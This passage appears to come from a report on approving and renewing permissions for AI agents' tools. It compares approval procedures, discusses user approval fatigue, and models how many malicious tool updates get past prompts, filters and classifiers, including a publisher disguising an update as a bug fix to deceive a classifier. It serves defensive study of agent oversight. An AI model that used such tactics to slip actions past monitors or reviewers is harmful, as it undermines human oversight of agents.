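Much less evidence exists on people who declare permissions for others. The rules in Claude Code's settings are perhaps the closest substitute, because programmers wrote them for future use. The broad permissions these rules give to interpreters suggest that people may grant far more than one task needs when they want fewer interruptions. Auto mode therefore ignores these broad rules while it is on, but doesn't delete them.

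Software could write some of the rules instead. Yan built a program that reads a tool's description and labels the actions the tool can take, such as sending, deleting or spending. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that the rule should have covered. When it sent uncertain cases to the user, 11 per cent could still run without review. The program also gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels across repeated runs. Yan concludes that it is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. It also relies on the descriptions, so a dishonest publisher could cause it to mislabel a tool.

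Administrators can set a policy for a whole organisation. According to Anthropic, the health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so it no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. This saves work, but one wrong setting affects everyone. None of these studies observed administrators renewing keys or reviewing old policies, so they don't show how many permissions remain only because no one has checked them.

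### When to ask for approval again

| Procedure | Work for people | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval per call | One decision for every call | The user can see the actual arguments | Constant prompts make approval a habit |
| Approval per task | One decision for every task | The user can judge the purpose as a whole | The agent may take steps she didn't foresee |
| Approval per tool | One decision for every tool | Few interruptions | The approval covers calls she never considered |
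| Renewed approval after every change | One decision for every change | No detected change takes effect unseen | Harmless updates distract from a malicious one |
| Renewed approval only when permissions change | Occasional decisions | Each prompt has a clear reason | A tool can misuse the permissions it already has |
| Silent renewal | None | Work continues without interruption | Unneeded permissions can last indefinitely |
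| Trial run without blocking | Somebody has to review the records | Mistakes in the rules don't stop anyone's work | Harmful calls still go through |

Approval per task can include decisions partway through the task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to one at the end. In the quarterly report example, the host could let the agent find the file and draft the message, then ask the user once before sending. She would see the recipient and the attachment together at the last point where she could prevent a mistake.

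Users often approve individual tools with an "always allow" button. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of the field, warns that this reduces fatigue but quietly increases what the agent can do unchecked. The review considers screening by risk the only approach that promises both few prompts and strong security, but lists no product that uses it. Claude Code's auto mode now uses a similar approach.

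The main choice in renewing approval after an update is which changes should trigger a prompt. Prompting only for new permissions would miss changes like the one in `postmark-mcp`, which needed none.

Silently renewing a short-lived token is reasonable if the approval behind it is still sound. Silently renewing the approval itself is more dangerous, because it removes a chance to notice that the agent no longer needs the tool. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A host could instead renew approvals for tools in regular use and let the others expire, much as Android removes permissions from unused apps.

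A trial run can help an operator correct the rules before enforcing them. ToolContractGate, for example, has a mode that records what it would have blocked. A trial run could have revealed the missing access options that left some of PORTICO's tasks unfinished. But it tests only the tasks that arise during the trial, and it helps only if the operator reads the records.

### A year of changes to 60 tools

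A simple calculation shows how many malicious changes might pass under these procedures. Suppose 1,000 users each have 60 tools, and make the following assumptions:

- Each tool has 12 harmless changes a year and a 1 per cent chance of a malicious one. This gives 720 harmless changes per user and 600 malicious changes among all the users.
- The host detects every change.
- A user who sees a long stream of prompts approves 95 per cent of malicious changes, the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts.
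- A filter accepts 95 per cent of harmless changes without asking, but also accepts 5 per cent of malicious ones by mistake.

The rates of change and the filter's error rates are illustrative, because the studies so far don't provide them for tools like these. Let *M* be the number of malicious changes, *f* the share that takes effect without a prompt and *a* the share of prompted malicious changes that users approve. The number that pass is

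*M* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *a*).

The third row of the table is based on the assumption that users pay more attention when they see fewer prompts, and so approve only 83 per cent of malicious changes, as the testers did early in their sessions. The last row is based on the same assumption, but the host asks for approval only when a change to a tool requires new permissions, which is assumed to be the case for 5 per cent of harmless changes and half of malicious ones.

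| Procedure | Prompts per user per year | Malicious changes that pass, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every change, 95% approval | 721 | 570 |
| Filter harmless changes, 95% approval | 37 | 572 |
| Filter harmless changes, 83% approval | 37 | 503 |
| Ask only about new permissions, 83% approval | 36 | 549 |

Filtering reduces the burden from about two prompts a day to three a month. It also raises the share of prompts that involve malicious changes from one in 1,201 to one in 64. But if users keep approving at the same rate, slightly more malicious changes pass than before, because the filter mistakenly lets some through. The number of harmless prompts doesn't appear in the formula, so removing them improves security only if users then pay more attention.

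Even the improvement to 83 per cent leaves most malicious changes in place. To stop half of all malicious changes with this filter, users would have to refuse at least 53 per cent of the ones they see. In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve every action refused 60 per cent of the excessive ones. Such a rate may therefore be possible with few prompts and clear descriptions, but it is unknown whether anyone could maintain it for a year.

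Automated blocking could have a larger effect. If a classifier stopped 89 per cent of malicious changes, as Anthropic's did with the planted commands, 66 would pass. If it also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless changes, the error rate in Anthropic's earlier test, each user would have about three harmless changes blocked per year. However, both rates come from tests of an agent's actions, and a publisher who disguised a malicious update as a bug fix might deceive the classifier more often.

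The calculation also depends heavily on the host detecting every change. If half of the 600 malicious changes altered only the code on a remote server, and the host compared only tool definitions, 300 would take effect without any prompt.
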